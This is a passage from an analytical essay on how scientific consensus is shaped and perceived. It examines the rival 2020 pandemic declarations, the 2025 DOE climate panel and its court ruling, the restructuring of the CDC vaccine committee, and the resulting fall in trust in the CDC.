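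Later experiments at Northwestern University did use climate change. The university reports in *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, and that a statement emphasising how widely experts agree reduced the weight participants gave to people who deny climate change. This is compatible with Koehler's results, which showed only that the full count did not completely undo the effect of the two comments. The experiments could not show whether the count helped, because all of Koehler's participants saw it.

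## Two rival declarations on pandemic policy in 2020

Critics of climate news coverage could compare it with several surveys of climate scientists. No such survey existed for Covid-19 policy in October 2020, when two groups of scientists published conflicting advice eleven days apart. Officials and journalists still told the public which group represented mainstream science.

Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October. They warned that lockdowns were reducing childhood vaccinations and cancer screening and damaging mental health, and proposed "focused protection" instead (text reproduced in UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Great Barrington Declaration*, 2023). People at minimal risk of dying would return to normal life at once and build up immunity by catching the virus, until enough people were immune for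 infections to stop rising, a state known as herd immunity. Meanwhile, society would shield the old and infirm, for example by staffing nursing homes with people who were already immune and delivering groceries to retired people.

The reply, the John Snow Memorandum, appeared in the Lancet on 15 October. Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They thought the first lockdowns had been essential and that some restrictions would probably have to continue for a short time, to cut infections to a level that testing, contact tracing and isolation could control until vaccines arrived. They also wanted to avoid further lockdowns, and cited Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand, where life had returned almost to normal.

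### Facts and values

Two of the factual claims seem to conflict but can both be true. Kulldorff and his co-authors wrote that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of Covid-19 as the young. Alwan and colleagues wrote that Covid-19 killed several times as large a share of the people it infected as seasonal flu. Suppose a fifth of a population has a 2% risk of dying if infected and everyone else has a risk a thousand times lower, 0.002%. The average risk is then about 0.4%, which is high for a whole population even though most people are in very little danger.

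In the same invented example, the number of deaths depends heavily on shielding. If 60% of a country of 10 million catches the virus, about 24,000 vulnerable people and about 100 others die. If shielding limits infections among the vulnerable to 15%, about 6,000 of them die. Alwan and colleagues thought such shielding was unrealistic, because vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions and outbreaks did not stay within one group.

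In the spring of 2020, Sweden's government kept restaurants and schools for under-16s open, urged people over 70 to isolate themselves and banned visits to nursing homes. *Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes* (Laage-Thomsen and Frandsen, 2022) reports that many nursing home residents still died. Those deaths are some evidence against the idea that shielding is easy, but Sweden's policy was not a full trial of the Great Barrington Declaration, which also called for frequent testing of nursing home staff and visitors.

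The two groups also disagreed about immunity. Alwan and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of lasting protection after infection, and that fading immunity would lead to repeated epidemics. Less than a year into the pandemic, nobody could have had evidence of immunity lasting for years, so its absence did not show that the declaration was wrong. But focused protection depended on lasting immunity, and the declaration gave no estimate of how long immunity would last. Zenone, Snyder and colleagues later pointed to Manaus, Brazil, where most people had caught the virus without herd immunity developing (*Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse*, 2022).

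The timing of vaccines mattered just as much. Alwan and colleagues expected them "within the coming months". Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-signed the declaration, thought a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous social harm (Hulme, in *COVID-19*). Mass vaccination began that December. A short wait strengthens the case for restrictions, because they can delay many infections until vaccines are available to prevent them.

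People who agreed on all these facts could still have disagreed about how to weigh a child's lost schooling against an older person's risk of death. Both groups said they were defending disadvantaged people. Kulldorff and his co-authors thought lockdowns hurt the working class most, while Alwan and colleagues thought uncontrolled infection would worsen existing inequalities and that isolating the vulnerable for long periods was "highly unethical". These values did not fully match party politics. Science for the People's *The Politics of Scientific Consensus*, a critique from the left, notes that the socialist magazine Jacobin also published ideas similar to those in the Great Barrington Declaration.

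### Hosts and signatures

The declaration is named after Great Barrington, Massachusetts, where its three authors wrote it at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). PolitiFact's *Great Barrington herd immunity document* describes AIER as a libertarian think tank. The three emailed a few colleagues, most of whom agreed to co-sign, according to Catholic Business Journal's *Focused Protection from COVID-19*. Heartland Daily News reprinted *The Great Barrington Declaration* while it was collecting signatures. Its publisher, the Heartland Institute, also holds conferences for climate contrarians.

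The John Snow Memorandum reported no sponsor but listed personal interests, including one author's work with Pfizer on animal models of the virus and another's seat on a Scottish government advisory group. Medical organisations such as the Global Sepsis Alliance later endorsed the memorandum.

The declaration's authors do not seem to have got their opinions from AIER. The New Statesman (2020) reported that Gupta had argued against general lockdowns from the start of the pandemic. The two groups also had similar employers. Kulldorff worked at Harvard, as did William Hanage, who co-wrote the memorandum, and Gupta worked at Oxford, as did Trisha Greenhalgh, another of the memorandum's authors.

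The declaration had far more signatures than the memorandum. *Citation impact and social media visibility* (Ioannidis, 2022) reports that in April 2021 the declaration's website counted 764,172 "concerned citizens", 41,895 medical practitioners and 13,796 medical and public health scientists. The memorandum's website listed 3,600 names. But 93% of the declaration's signers claimed no medical or scientific role, and the rest selected their own category on an online form. Early signers included a "Dr. Johnny Bananas", according to PolitiFact. The site gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the scientists, so outsiders could not check the total.

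### Comparing citations and Twitter followers

John Ioannidis, the Stanford epidemiologist who had also commented on the salt dispute, tested whether the declaration was a minority view among experts. He compared the declaration's 47 original signatories with 34 from the memorandum, although the Lancet letter lists only 31 authors. He counted scientists as top-cited if they ranked in the top 2% of their field, or the top 100,000 in all of science, on an index combining six citation measures.

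| | Declaration (47 people) | Memorandum (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-cited over their career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited by either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account in April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Had more than 50,000 followers | 3 (6%) | 10 (29%) |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |

Ioannidis writes that the share of top-cited scientists was "modestly higher" for the declaration. That is true for citations over whole careers, but the other two measures show almost no difference, and chance could explain the differences on all three. He concludes that the memorandum's strength on Twitter may have created the impression that most experts supported it, an impression that the citations "clearly contradicted". AIER used the study to argue that the declaration's supporters were not oddballs.

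The study also used the Kardashian index, which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number expected from their citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations would be expected to have about 825 followers, so one with 8,250 would have an index of 10. The index began as something of a joke, and its use caused much of the anger at the study. In *Science Kardashians versus the Great Barrington Declaration* (Respectful Insolence, 2022), the surgeon David Gorski accused Ioannidis of using it to attack the memorandum's signatories.

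A more serious criticism, made by Andrew Gelman in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), published in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, is that the study assessed the expertise of people who signed, not how experts as a whole divided. As with the economists' rival letters on the minimum wage, even a small minority of experts could have supplied the names. Ioannidis acknowledges that the great majority of the most influential scientists signed neither document. His *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020), published two days before the declaration, argued that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth.

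The Twitter figures also do not show that social media shaped anyone's view of the consensus. Ioannidis did not measure news coverage or public beliefs, and many of these scientists probably gained their followers because journalists were already quoting them.

Critics also questioned Ioannidis's neutrality. He declared that he had signed neither document and had friends among the signatories of both. Gelman called him a backer of the declaration, and Gorski wrote in *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024) that Ioannidis had refused to sign it, but not because he disagreed with its premise. Gorski was no more neutral, since he and Gavin Yamey, an author of the memorandum, had written an essay that portrayed the declaration's supporters as "new merchants of doubt".

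### Surveys of individual scientists

In November and December 2020, Laage-Thomsen and Frandsen individually surveyed specialists in medicine, public health, laboratory science and economics in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, most of whom had appeared in the news. Of the 982 people contacted, 232 (24%) replied. A quarter of the respondents agreed with a statement of focused protection that closely followed the wording of the Great Barrington Declaration.

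Not all of the other three-quarters were opponents, since some neither agreed nor disagreed. On the other hand, the statement described focused protection as the best approach "to reaching herd immunity", which someone could accept without wanting to pursue herd immunity. Laage-Thomsen and Frandsen also suspected that the survey appealed to more critical voices. Still, most Swedish respondents thought their government had done too little to save lives, which suggests that a majority preferred stricter measures.

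Support for focused protection was not detectably linked to an expert's discipline, seniority, work for a national public health institution or role in advising the government, although a sample of 232 could miss modest differences. The toxicologists' answers, by contrast, differed by employer.

In *Probing academic consensus on COVID-19 mitigation*, Fanelli (2020) used an anonymous international poll to ask researchers who had published on relevant subjects how far they supported a policy like the declaration's, on a five-point scale from "none" to "fully". The most common answers were "none" and "partially", and few people supported it fully. Researchers in clinical medicine tended towards partial support, women were less favourable than men, and researchers in poorer countries were more favourable than those in rich ones. But only 97 of the 1,755 people invited answered, and they could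 see earlier results before voting. Fanelli warned that the poll did not show a lack of consensus among scientists.

Neither survey gives a reliable figure for epidemiologists in Britain or the United States, where the argument was loudest. The Nordic survey gives the better estimate, and it suggests that most did not support focused protection, though the minority who did was too large to call fringe.

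### How officials and journals described scientific opinion

Alwan and colleagues put "scientific consensus" in the title of their letter and offered "our view of the current evidence-based consensus". They cited eight works, none of them a survey of scientists. Opponents of lockdowns made similar claims to consensus. In October 2020 a German association of doctors rejected lockdown-like measures. According to *Schreiben von Virologen/innen in Deutschland*, a protest published by the Society for Virology, the association seemed to be speaking for science and medicine as a whole but certainly did not speak for most virologists.

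American health officials were blunter. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the scientists who wrote the declaration "a fringe component of epidemiology" in the Washington Post. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, called their proposals "total nonsense" (Humanize's *Former public health officials undermine public trust with conduct unbecoming scientists* (2023)).

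In private emails from October 2020, Collins asked Fauci for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises, and Fauci sent back a critical article from Wired, according to AIER, which obtained the exchange through a freedom of information request. In December 2021, a House subcommittee released the email in which Collins wrote of "fringe epidemiologists", Fox News reported.

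Yet some health officials had supported a similar idea only months before. Laage-Thomsen and Frandsen report that in March 2020 the health agencies of Denmark and Norway favoured slowing the virus rather than suppressing it, but their governments overruled them. That month Britain's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said that the aim was not to suppress the peak completely, and that people would "build up some kind of herd immunity".

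Zenone and colleagues examined press coverage of the argument in 400 British and 144 American articles about herd immunity. About half the articles in each country included a statement that herd immunity through infection was viable, while 75% of the British and 88% of the American articles included one that it was not. They concluded that the coverage contained false balance.

Their own figures only partly support this. Among academics, 33% of statements on the question in British articles and 26% in American ones were favourable, close to the quarter of Nordic experts who backed focused protection. The comparison is rough because the study counted statements rather than people, and a few vocal academics made many of the favourable ones. The imbalance was clearer among officials. In Britain, 78% of statements by unelected government figures were favourable, compared with 4% of those by people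 in public health and medicine.

### Inflated dissent or overstated agreement

Critics of the declaration argue that AIER, a think tank, made a small group of dissenters look like a large movement. The evidence partly supports this. AIER gave the authors a venue and publicity, and the vast majority of the signatures in the headline total came from members of the public. But AIER promoted views that established scientists already held. In a letter to the BMJ, AIER rejected the "merchants of doubt" charge as a misrepresentation. GD's Political Animal reposted the letter as *AIER responds to anti-GBD screed in BMJ* (2021).

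The declaration's defenders argue that officials and journals exaggerated the agreement against it by discouraging dissent. The word "fringe" probably understated support for focused protection, at least if opinion elsewhere resembled that in the Nordic countries. It is harder to establish whether the word silenced anyone. Asking for a published rebuttal is a normal response to a claim one thinks is dangerous, and Collins's email was private, so it could not have intimidated other scientists at the time. His public remarks could have intimidated them, since NIH funds much of America's medical research. Ioannidis and Fanelli both warned that hostility might keep scientists quiet, but neither measured how many stayed quiet because of it.

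Later assessments have not brought the two sides together. In January 2022, before the Omicron variant had spread through all of the populations being compared, Zenone and colleagues wrote that Sweden had suffered considerably more infections and deaths than similar countries. Collins stood by his criticism of the declaration in an interview with congressional investigators in January 2024 (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Wenstrup Issues Key Takeaways from Interview with Dr. Francis Collins*). In *Five Years of COVID-19* (2025), Germany's Society for Virology complained that public debate increasingly distorted the scientific facts and the circumstances in which governments had made decisions. Within days of that statement, Bhattacharya took charge of NIH, the agency Collins had led.

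## Two US advisory panels rebuilt by appointment, 2025 and 2026

The think tank that hosted the Great Barrington Declaration could give its authors publicity but no official standing. In 2025 two US cabinet secretaries gave dissenting experts that standing by appointing them to government advisory panels. Energy Secretary Chris Wright formed a group of five climate researchers. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed every member of a vaccine committee and chose their replacements. In most of the earlier cases it was hard to tell how the experts came to be divided, but here there is little doubt, because the secretaries picked the members.

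### Five researchers and one report

Wright created the Climate Working Group in March 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history of *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Its members were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for questioning mainstream climate science or policy. The White House also dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

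The group's work was meant to inform the decision on whether to repeal the endangerment finding, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally determined in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Most federal regulation of these gases rests on the finding, and the new administration wanted to repeal it. In April 2025 an Energy Department official told the group that its task was "to provide an update on the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". Days later an official wrote that the EPA had agreed to wait for the group's work and use it. Both emails appear in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund is an environmental group that sued over the panel and chose which emails to quote, but the emails come from records that the government released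 under a court order.

The five authors wrote in their report that they had accepted the work on condition that no official would have editorial oversight, and that the department had kept its promise. This may well be true, but an official who knows what the authors think and sets their question has little need to edit them. In Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, a drug company gets its results in a similar way, by funding researchers whose methods already suit it.

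The department published the report on 29 July 2025. The report argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good. It also took contrarian positions on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, whether climate change makes hurricanes more intense, and how extra carbon dioxide affects farming, according to Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science*. It did not deny that people affect the climate, and its conclusion refers to a climate changing "under both natural and human influences".

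### Replies from other scientists

About a month later, more than 85 scientists and other experts published a 459-page reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Dessler and Kopp, who organised it, wrote that the evidence for human-caused climate change and its dangers to public health had grown stronger since 2009, and that the DOE report's five authors had failed to represent this. Separately, 114 public health researchers sent the EPA a similar rebuttal.

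A report can mislead even when it cites research correctly. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*) that the climate report accurately cited her finding that some crops grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. But it omitted the experiments' finding that wheat and rice lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins when carbon dioxide doubled.

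The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, concluded in their own 135-page assessment that the science linking emissions to public harm had strengthened since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

The number of people on each side is weak evidence. The scientists who wrote the 459-page reply organised themselves, so they presumably already objected to the report, just as Wright's five already doubted the mainstream view. Surveys and counts of papers, which put agreement among climate specialists at 97% or more, are a better guide to how unusual the five are. But they measure agreement that humans are causing the warming, and much of the report concerns how harmful the warming will be. The National Academies' assessment is more relevant to that question, though it too depends on whom the Academies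 chose to write it.

### The authors' defence

Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, noted that the public had submitted more than 2,300 comments in a month, but called most of those she read "non-substantive cheerleading". In the letter that dissolved the group in September 2025, Wright wrote that the report and the comments had brought "much-needed debate".

Spencer, another of the authors, argues in *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts* that the mainstream panels were also chosen by appointment. He recalls that sceptics took part in the early work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but that the organisers later stopped inviting people such as Christy to be lead authors. Others, such as the hurricane researcher Chris Landsea, withdrew because they thought the panel was misrepresenting their science. If Spencer is right, these invitation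 decisions and withdrawals made the IPCC's authors more uniform in their views than climate scientists as a whole, and its reports may overstate agreement on disputed subjects such as hurricanes.

This would be a good reason not to treat the IPCC's authors as a representative sample. But it would not explain the wider consensus, because surveys of individual scientists and counts of published papers don't depend on whom the IPCC invites. A panel made up entirely of sceptics would not correct the imbalance either, because a reader who consulted both panels would learn what each side's strongest advocates think, but not how many scientists agree with them.

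In the released emails, McKitrick, who co-wrote the report, drafted a mock verdict on it from the National Academies, according to RealClimate, a blog whose contributors are critical of the group. In his draft, the Academies grant that the report "makes some valid points" but call it "unfortunately biased". RealClimate treats this as close to self-awareness, but McKitrick may only have meant that the Academies would be hostile whatever the report contained.

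In February 2026 Christy, Koonin and McKitrick debated Andrew Dessler, one of the organisers of the scientists' reply, at the University of Texas at Austin. RealClimate notes that Dessler appeared alone, so the audience heard three critics of mainstream climate science and one defender. Koehler's experiments suggest that even one speaker from each side would have led some people to underestimate how much experts agree.

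### What the law requires of advisory panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership, hold open meetings and make their records public. According to The Wildlife Society, Congress passed it to prevent secret or biased outside influence on government decisions while still letting agencies use outside expertise. The balance requirement limits how far an official can stack a committee, while open meetings and records let everyone else see whom the official chose and what those members were asked to do.

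Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) argued that the department had hidden the panel's existence for months and had chosen every member for their scepticism. The government replied that the law did not apply because it exempts groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with an official. After Wright dissolved the panel on 3 September, government lawyers also argued that there was nothing left to decide.

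William Young, the federal judge in the case, rejected the exemption two weeks later. In *Order*, Young (2025) contrasted the group with a 1970s White House programme that brought in entirely new people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. Wright's group had fixed members and produced a single report. The group also recommended an approach to climate policy, and Young wrote that calling this a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

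Clark (2025), in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, reported that the government stopped contesting the claim in December. On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the department had broken the law. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it had violated requirements for open meetings, public records and fair balance. The records showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

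The ruling had little practical effect on the report. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence against it. Young also declined to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online, a decision the department welcomed. By then the group had finished its work and no longer existed.

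The ruling also does not settle how many dissenters a balanced panel needs. A panel made up only of five sceptics was an easy case, and the government had stopped defending it. Young did not decide whether the report's scientific claims were correct.

### A repeal that no longer used the report

When the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding in the summer of 2025, it cited the group's work 22 times, by the Environmental Defense Fund's count. The EPA argued, among other things, that there was too little reliable evidence to keep the finding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this argument relied heavily on a draft the group had submitted in May.

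The EPA announced the final repeal on 12 February 2026, two weeks after Young's ruling, and dropped that argument. In a footnote, the agency wrote that, because of concerns raised by some commenters, it "is not relying" on the report "for any aspect of this final action". It gives legal grounds instead in the rule's summary, in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency now holds that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, and adds that such standards would make no material difference to the harms described in 2009.

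Dessler told Inside Climate News that the agency left the report out because it "couldn't defend it in court". That is plausible, but relying on the legal argument could also make the repeal harder to undo. If the courts accept that argument, future administrations will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, as the Harvard programme points out. If the repeal had been based on scientific doubt, the next administration could have commissioned another assessment. In April 2025 one of the group's own members sent the others an essay and called it a good explanation of why the administration might prefer to act without a scientific report.

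In a statement to Inside Climate News, the EPA denied any dealings with the group. This denial is hard to reconcile with the emails about waiting for the group's work, although the emails give only the Energy Department's account of what the EPA had agreed to.

Whether the repeal is free of the report's influence is also disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that the final rule still depends on challenges to basic climate science, which the agency now presents as legal arguments.

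Health and environmental groups, 24 states and an association of electric vehicle companies have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the repeal. On 29 July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case. In their motion, quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they argue that the EPA replaced an analysis based on the group's draft with a new one that used methods and data the public had never seen. Menton opposes the lawsuits and considers the motion a delaying tactic. In mid-August the court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a climate-sceptic blog.

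### Seventeen new vacancies on the vaccine committee

Unlike Wright's group, which was new and had no powers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) was founded in 1964 and has considerable influence over American medicine. Its members review the evidence on each vaccine in public, vote, and send recommendations to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Recommendations that the CDC adopts affect the childhood schedule and insurance coverage (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the government provides through the Vaccines for Children programme.

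In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members. Most of the replacements were more sceptical of vaccines, according to TechTarget. One of them was Martin Kulldorff, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration.

Kennedy explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal article that month, writing that the committee suffered from persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. The health department added that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028.

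Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern on any panel that judges commercial products, but they would justify removing only the members who had them, not all 17. The rubber stamp charge is hard to assess from votes alone. The committee normally considers vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration has already approved or is about to approve, so even strict members would probably recommend most of them. The point about 2028 concerns control. When members' terms end in different years, a new secretary has to work for some time with people a predecessor chose, and removing everyone at once took away that limit.

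The new committee soon departed from earlier policy. Later in June it voted to remove thimerosal, a rarely used preservative containing mercury, from flu vaccines. In September it recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, according to *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know* (Lee, 2025).

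In January 2026 the CDC announced a much larger change. Together with revisions that began in October, it cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. The CDC kept measles, mumps, rubella and polio vaccines on the routine list, left flu and Covid-19 vaccines for parents to discuss with a doctor, and limited routine hepatitis B vaccination to certain children at high risk. Axios (2026) reported that the new schedule was closer to Denmark's. Kennedy predicted that it would "rebuild trust in public health".

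### A committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical organisations challenged these changes in court. They objected to the new members' qualifications and to how Kennedy had appointed them, and argued that some of the recommendations contradicted the scientific evidence. On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the schedule changes and the new appointments while the case continued, which left the committee with too few members to hold a valid vote.

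The administration tried several ways around the order. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*, published in June, lists two rewritten charters in April and May, an executive order in late May, and a request, 88 days after the ruling, to speed up the appeal. The government argued that the committee had to meet in time to advise on autumn vaccines. According to the article, Murphy had blocked only the current appointees, so Kennedy could have appointed others through the usual vetting process. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, is not neutral, because it runs one of the rival sources of vaccine advice.

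A further charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* feared that it would make it easier for Kennedy to limit access. Changing a panel's charter can change its conclusions even if its members stay the same, because the charter determines which questions they consider.

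In the autumn President Trump issued another executive order on childhood vaccines. KFF reports that it called for replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate ones, given over several visits. In a KFF poll published on 20 October, about half of parents mistakenly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children.

Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that federal vaccine recommendations had stopped by September, even though the Food and Drug Administration had just approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults. At a conference that autumn Rochelle Walensky, who directed the CDC under President Biden, listed other questions the committee had left unanswered, including whether to offer babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and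 whether people over 75 need a second vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus. In November the health department was still accepting nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December 2026.

### Rival recommendations

Medical societies responded to the new committee by publishing their own vaccine recommendations as an alternative to the federal schedule. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called their work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said the societies lack the resources to replace a properly functioning committee. The societies also cannot decide what the Vaccines for Children programme provides.

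The Vaccine Integrity Project, which CIDRAP runs, reviews the evidence that such recommendations depend on. It publishes its search protocols so that others can check whether its reviewers left out any studies. When two groups of experts accuse each other of bias, a reader who trusts neither can at least use such protocols to check whether both considered the same studies. Trinquart and colleagues found that reviews of salt research often did not consider the same studies.

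States have divided too, largely along party lines. According to KFF slides from February 2026, many states, mostly Democratic-led, no longer tie their vaccine policies to the federal recommendations, and some have formed regional health alliances. Republican-led Idaho and Florida were moving to reduce school vaccination requirements. Private insurers promised to keep covering all the vaccines without charge through 2026, so the federal changes affected the advice insured families heard more than what they paid.

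Doctors had to choose which vaccine schedule to follow. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* that some paediatricians now send parents to other websites, including their own practice's, instead of the CDC's.

Replacing 17 committee members was enough to make expert opinion look evenly split to a parent counting institutions, with the CDC on one side and the American Academy of Pediatrics on the other. The medical societies all agreed, which is good evidence that the new committee was not typical of the profession, though such societies' statements can be more uniform than their members' opinions.

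### Trust in the CDC

*One Year In* (2026), by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of American adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in March 2025, before Kennedy replaced the committee, to 50% in a survey conducted from 19 March to 1 April 2026. The share had stayed between 74% and 78% in four surveys from 2022 to 2025.

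Almost all the net loss was in strong trust. The share who trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal" fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who trusted them "somewhat" hardly changed, from 39% to 38%. Many people probably moved from strong to moderate trust as others moved from moderate trust to distrust.

KFF asked more narrowly whether people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The table compares the two organisations' results. The overall KFF figure for 2023 comes from TechTarget.

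| Group | Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2025 | Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2026 | KFF, September 2023 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% | 63% | 47% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 88% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 61% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 40% | 43% |

In both polls, Democrats account for most of the fall in trust. They lost most of the trust they had, while trust among Republicans rose by 3 or 4 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. If Democrats, independents and Republicans each made up a third of adults, the changes in the Harvard survey would average out to a fall of 28 points, close to the actual 27, and Democrats would account for about 19 of those 28 points. The polls therefore give little support to Kennedy's argument that a clean sweep would restore confidence.

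The two polls' figures for Democrats in early 2026 are 34% and 55%. The questions differ, and Murphy's order came between the polls, only three days before the second began. Neither difference obviously explains the 21-point gap, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the change than on its exact size.

### Other reasons for the fall

These polls cannot show how much of the fall the committee caused, because too much else happened at the federal health agencies that year. In the Harvard survey, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations, 66% that leaders had the wrong priorities, and 61% that the agencies had cut programmes too much. Only the first complaint is closely related to the choice of panel members, and it applies just as well to Kennedy.

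Trust in state and local health departments also fell, by 14 and 12 points, although Kennedy does not appoint their staff. If the 14-point fall reflects a general loss of trust in public health agencies, causes specific to the CDC explain only about 13 points of its 27-point fall. That estimate may be too low, because losing trust in the CDC may also have made people more suspicious of their state health department. In that case, part of the 14-point fall is also due to events in Washington.

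The decline also started long before 2025, at least by KFF's measures. KFF's *Poll* (2026) reports that 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC early in the pandemic, when the question was about the coronavirus. By 2023, well before Kennedy took office, fewer than half as many Republicans trusted its information on vaccines. Some Democrats would probably have lost trust in an agency run by the Trump administration even if Kennedy had left the committee alone.

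KFF also asked whether the new childhood schedule had changed people's trust in federal health agencies. Of those who had heard at least something about the schedule, 53% said it made them trust the agencies less, 14% said more and 33% said it made no difference. Only about half of adults had heard that much, so just over a quarter of all adults reported losing trust. Some of them may have already distrusted the agencies and used the question to express disapproval. Even if all of them did lose trust because of the schedule, many may not have known that Kennedy had replaced the committee.

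Losing trust in the CDC can be reasonable. If a secretary picks a panel's members for their views, their agreement is weaker evidence of what specialists think, and outsiders should give the panel's recommendations less weight. Parents then need to know where else to look. In an Axios/Ipsos poll from early March 2026, described in CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, 8% had more in the CDC, and more than half favoured neither.

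## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

The table's figures for how divided experts were are in different units, from percentages of experts to estimated effects on output, so the cases can't be ranked precisely by size of division. In the fourth column, "weaker" means that outsiders would have thought experts agreed less than they did, and "stronger" means that outsiders would have thought they agreed more.

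| Case | Main route to the division | Size of the difference | Effect on perceived consensus | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American physicians | Selection and attrition | Democrats in Republican areas were about twice as likely to move away as Republicans | Probably stronger within a practice | Good for moves, mixed for effects on treatment |
| Academic economists | Probably selection by field | Top tax rate of 77% at the left end of the fitted line, 60% at the right | Stronger in panel averages, weaker in rival letters | Weak |
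| Central banks | Unclear | Average peak effect of QE on output of 1.75%, against 1.00% in academic papers | Stronger | Weak, and the gap itself is disputed |
| Toxicologists and workplace health scientists | Probably selection, with unknown influence | 80% in industry believed in a safe dose, 37% in government | Stronger for anyone who asked one employer | Weak |
| Passive smoking and salt | Industry ties (passive smoking), long-held beliefs (salt) | 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco ties found no harm, 13% of the rest | Weaker for passive smoking, stronger in salt guidelines | Weak |
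| Climate science | Selection by think tanks, selective expression at ExxonMobil | Under 1% of abstracts rejected human-caused warming, but over 92% of books denying environmental problems had think tank links | Weaker | Good for ExxonMobil, weak for think tanks |
| Pandemic declarations | Selection, as scientists chose which text to sign | About a quarter of surveyed Nordic experts backed focused protection | Weaker through signature totals, stronger through the word "fringe" | Weak |
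| US advisory panels | Appointment | All five climate authors were known critics of mainstream science or policy; all 17 vaccine advisers lost their seats | Weaker | Strong for membership, weak for public trust |

### Where researchers observed selection and where they inferred it

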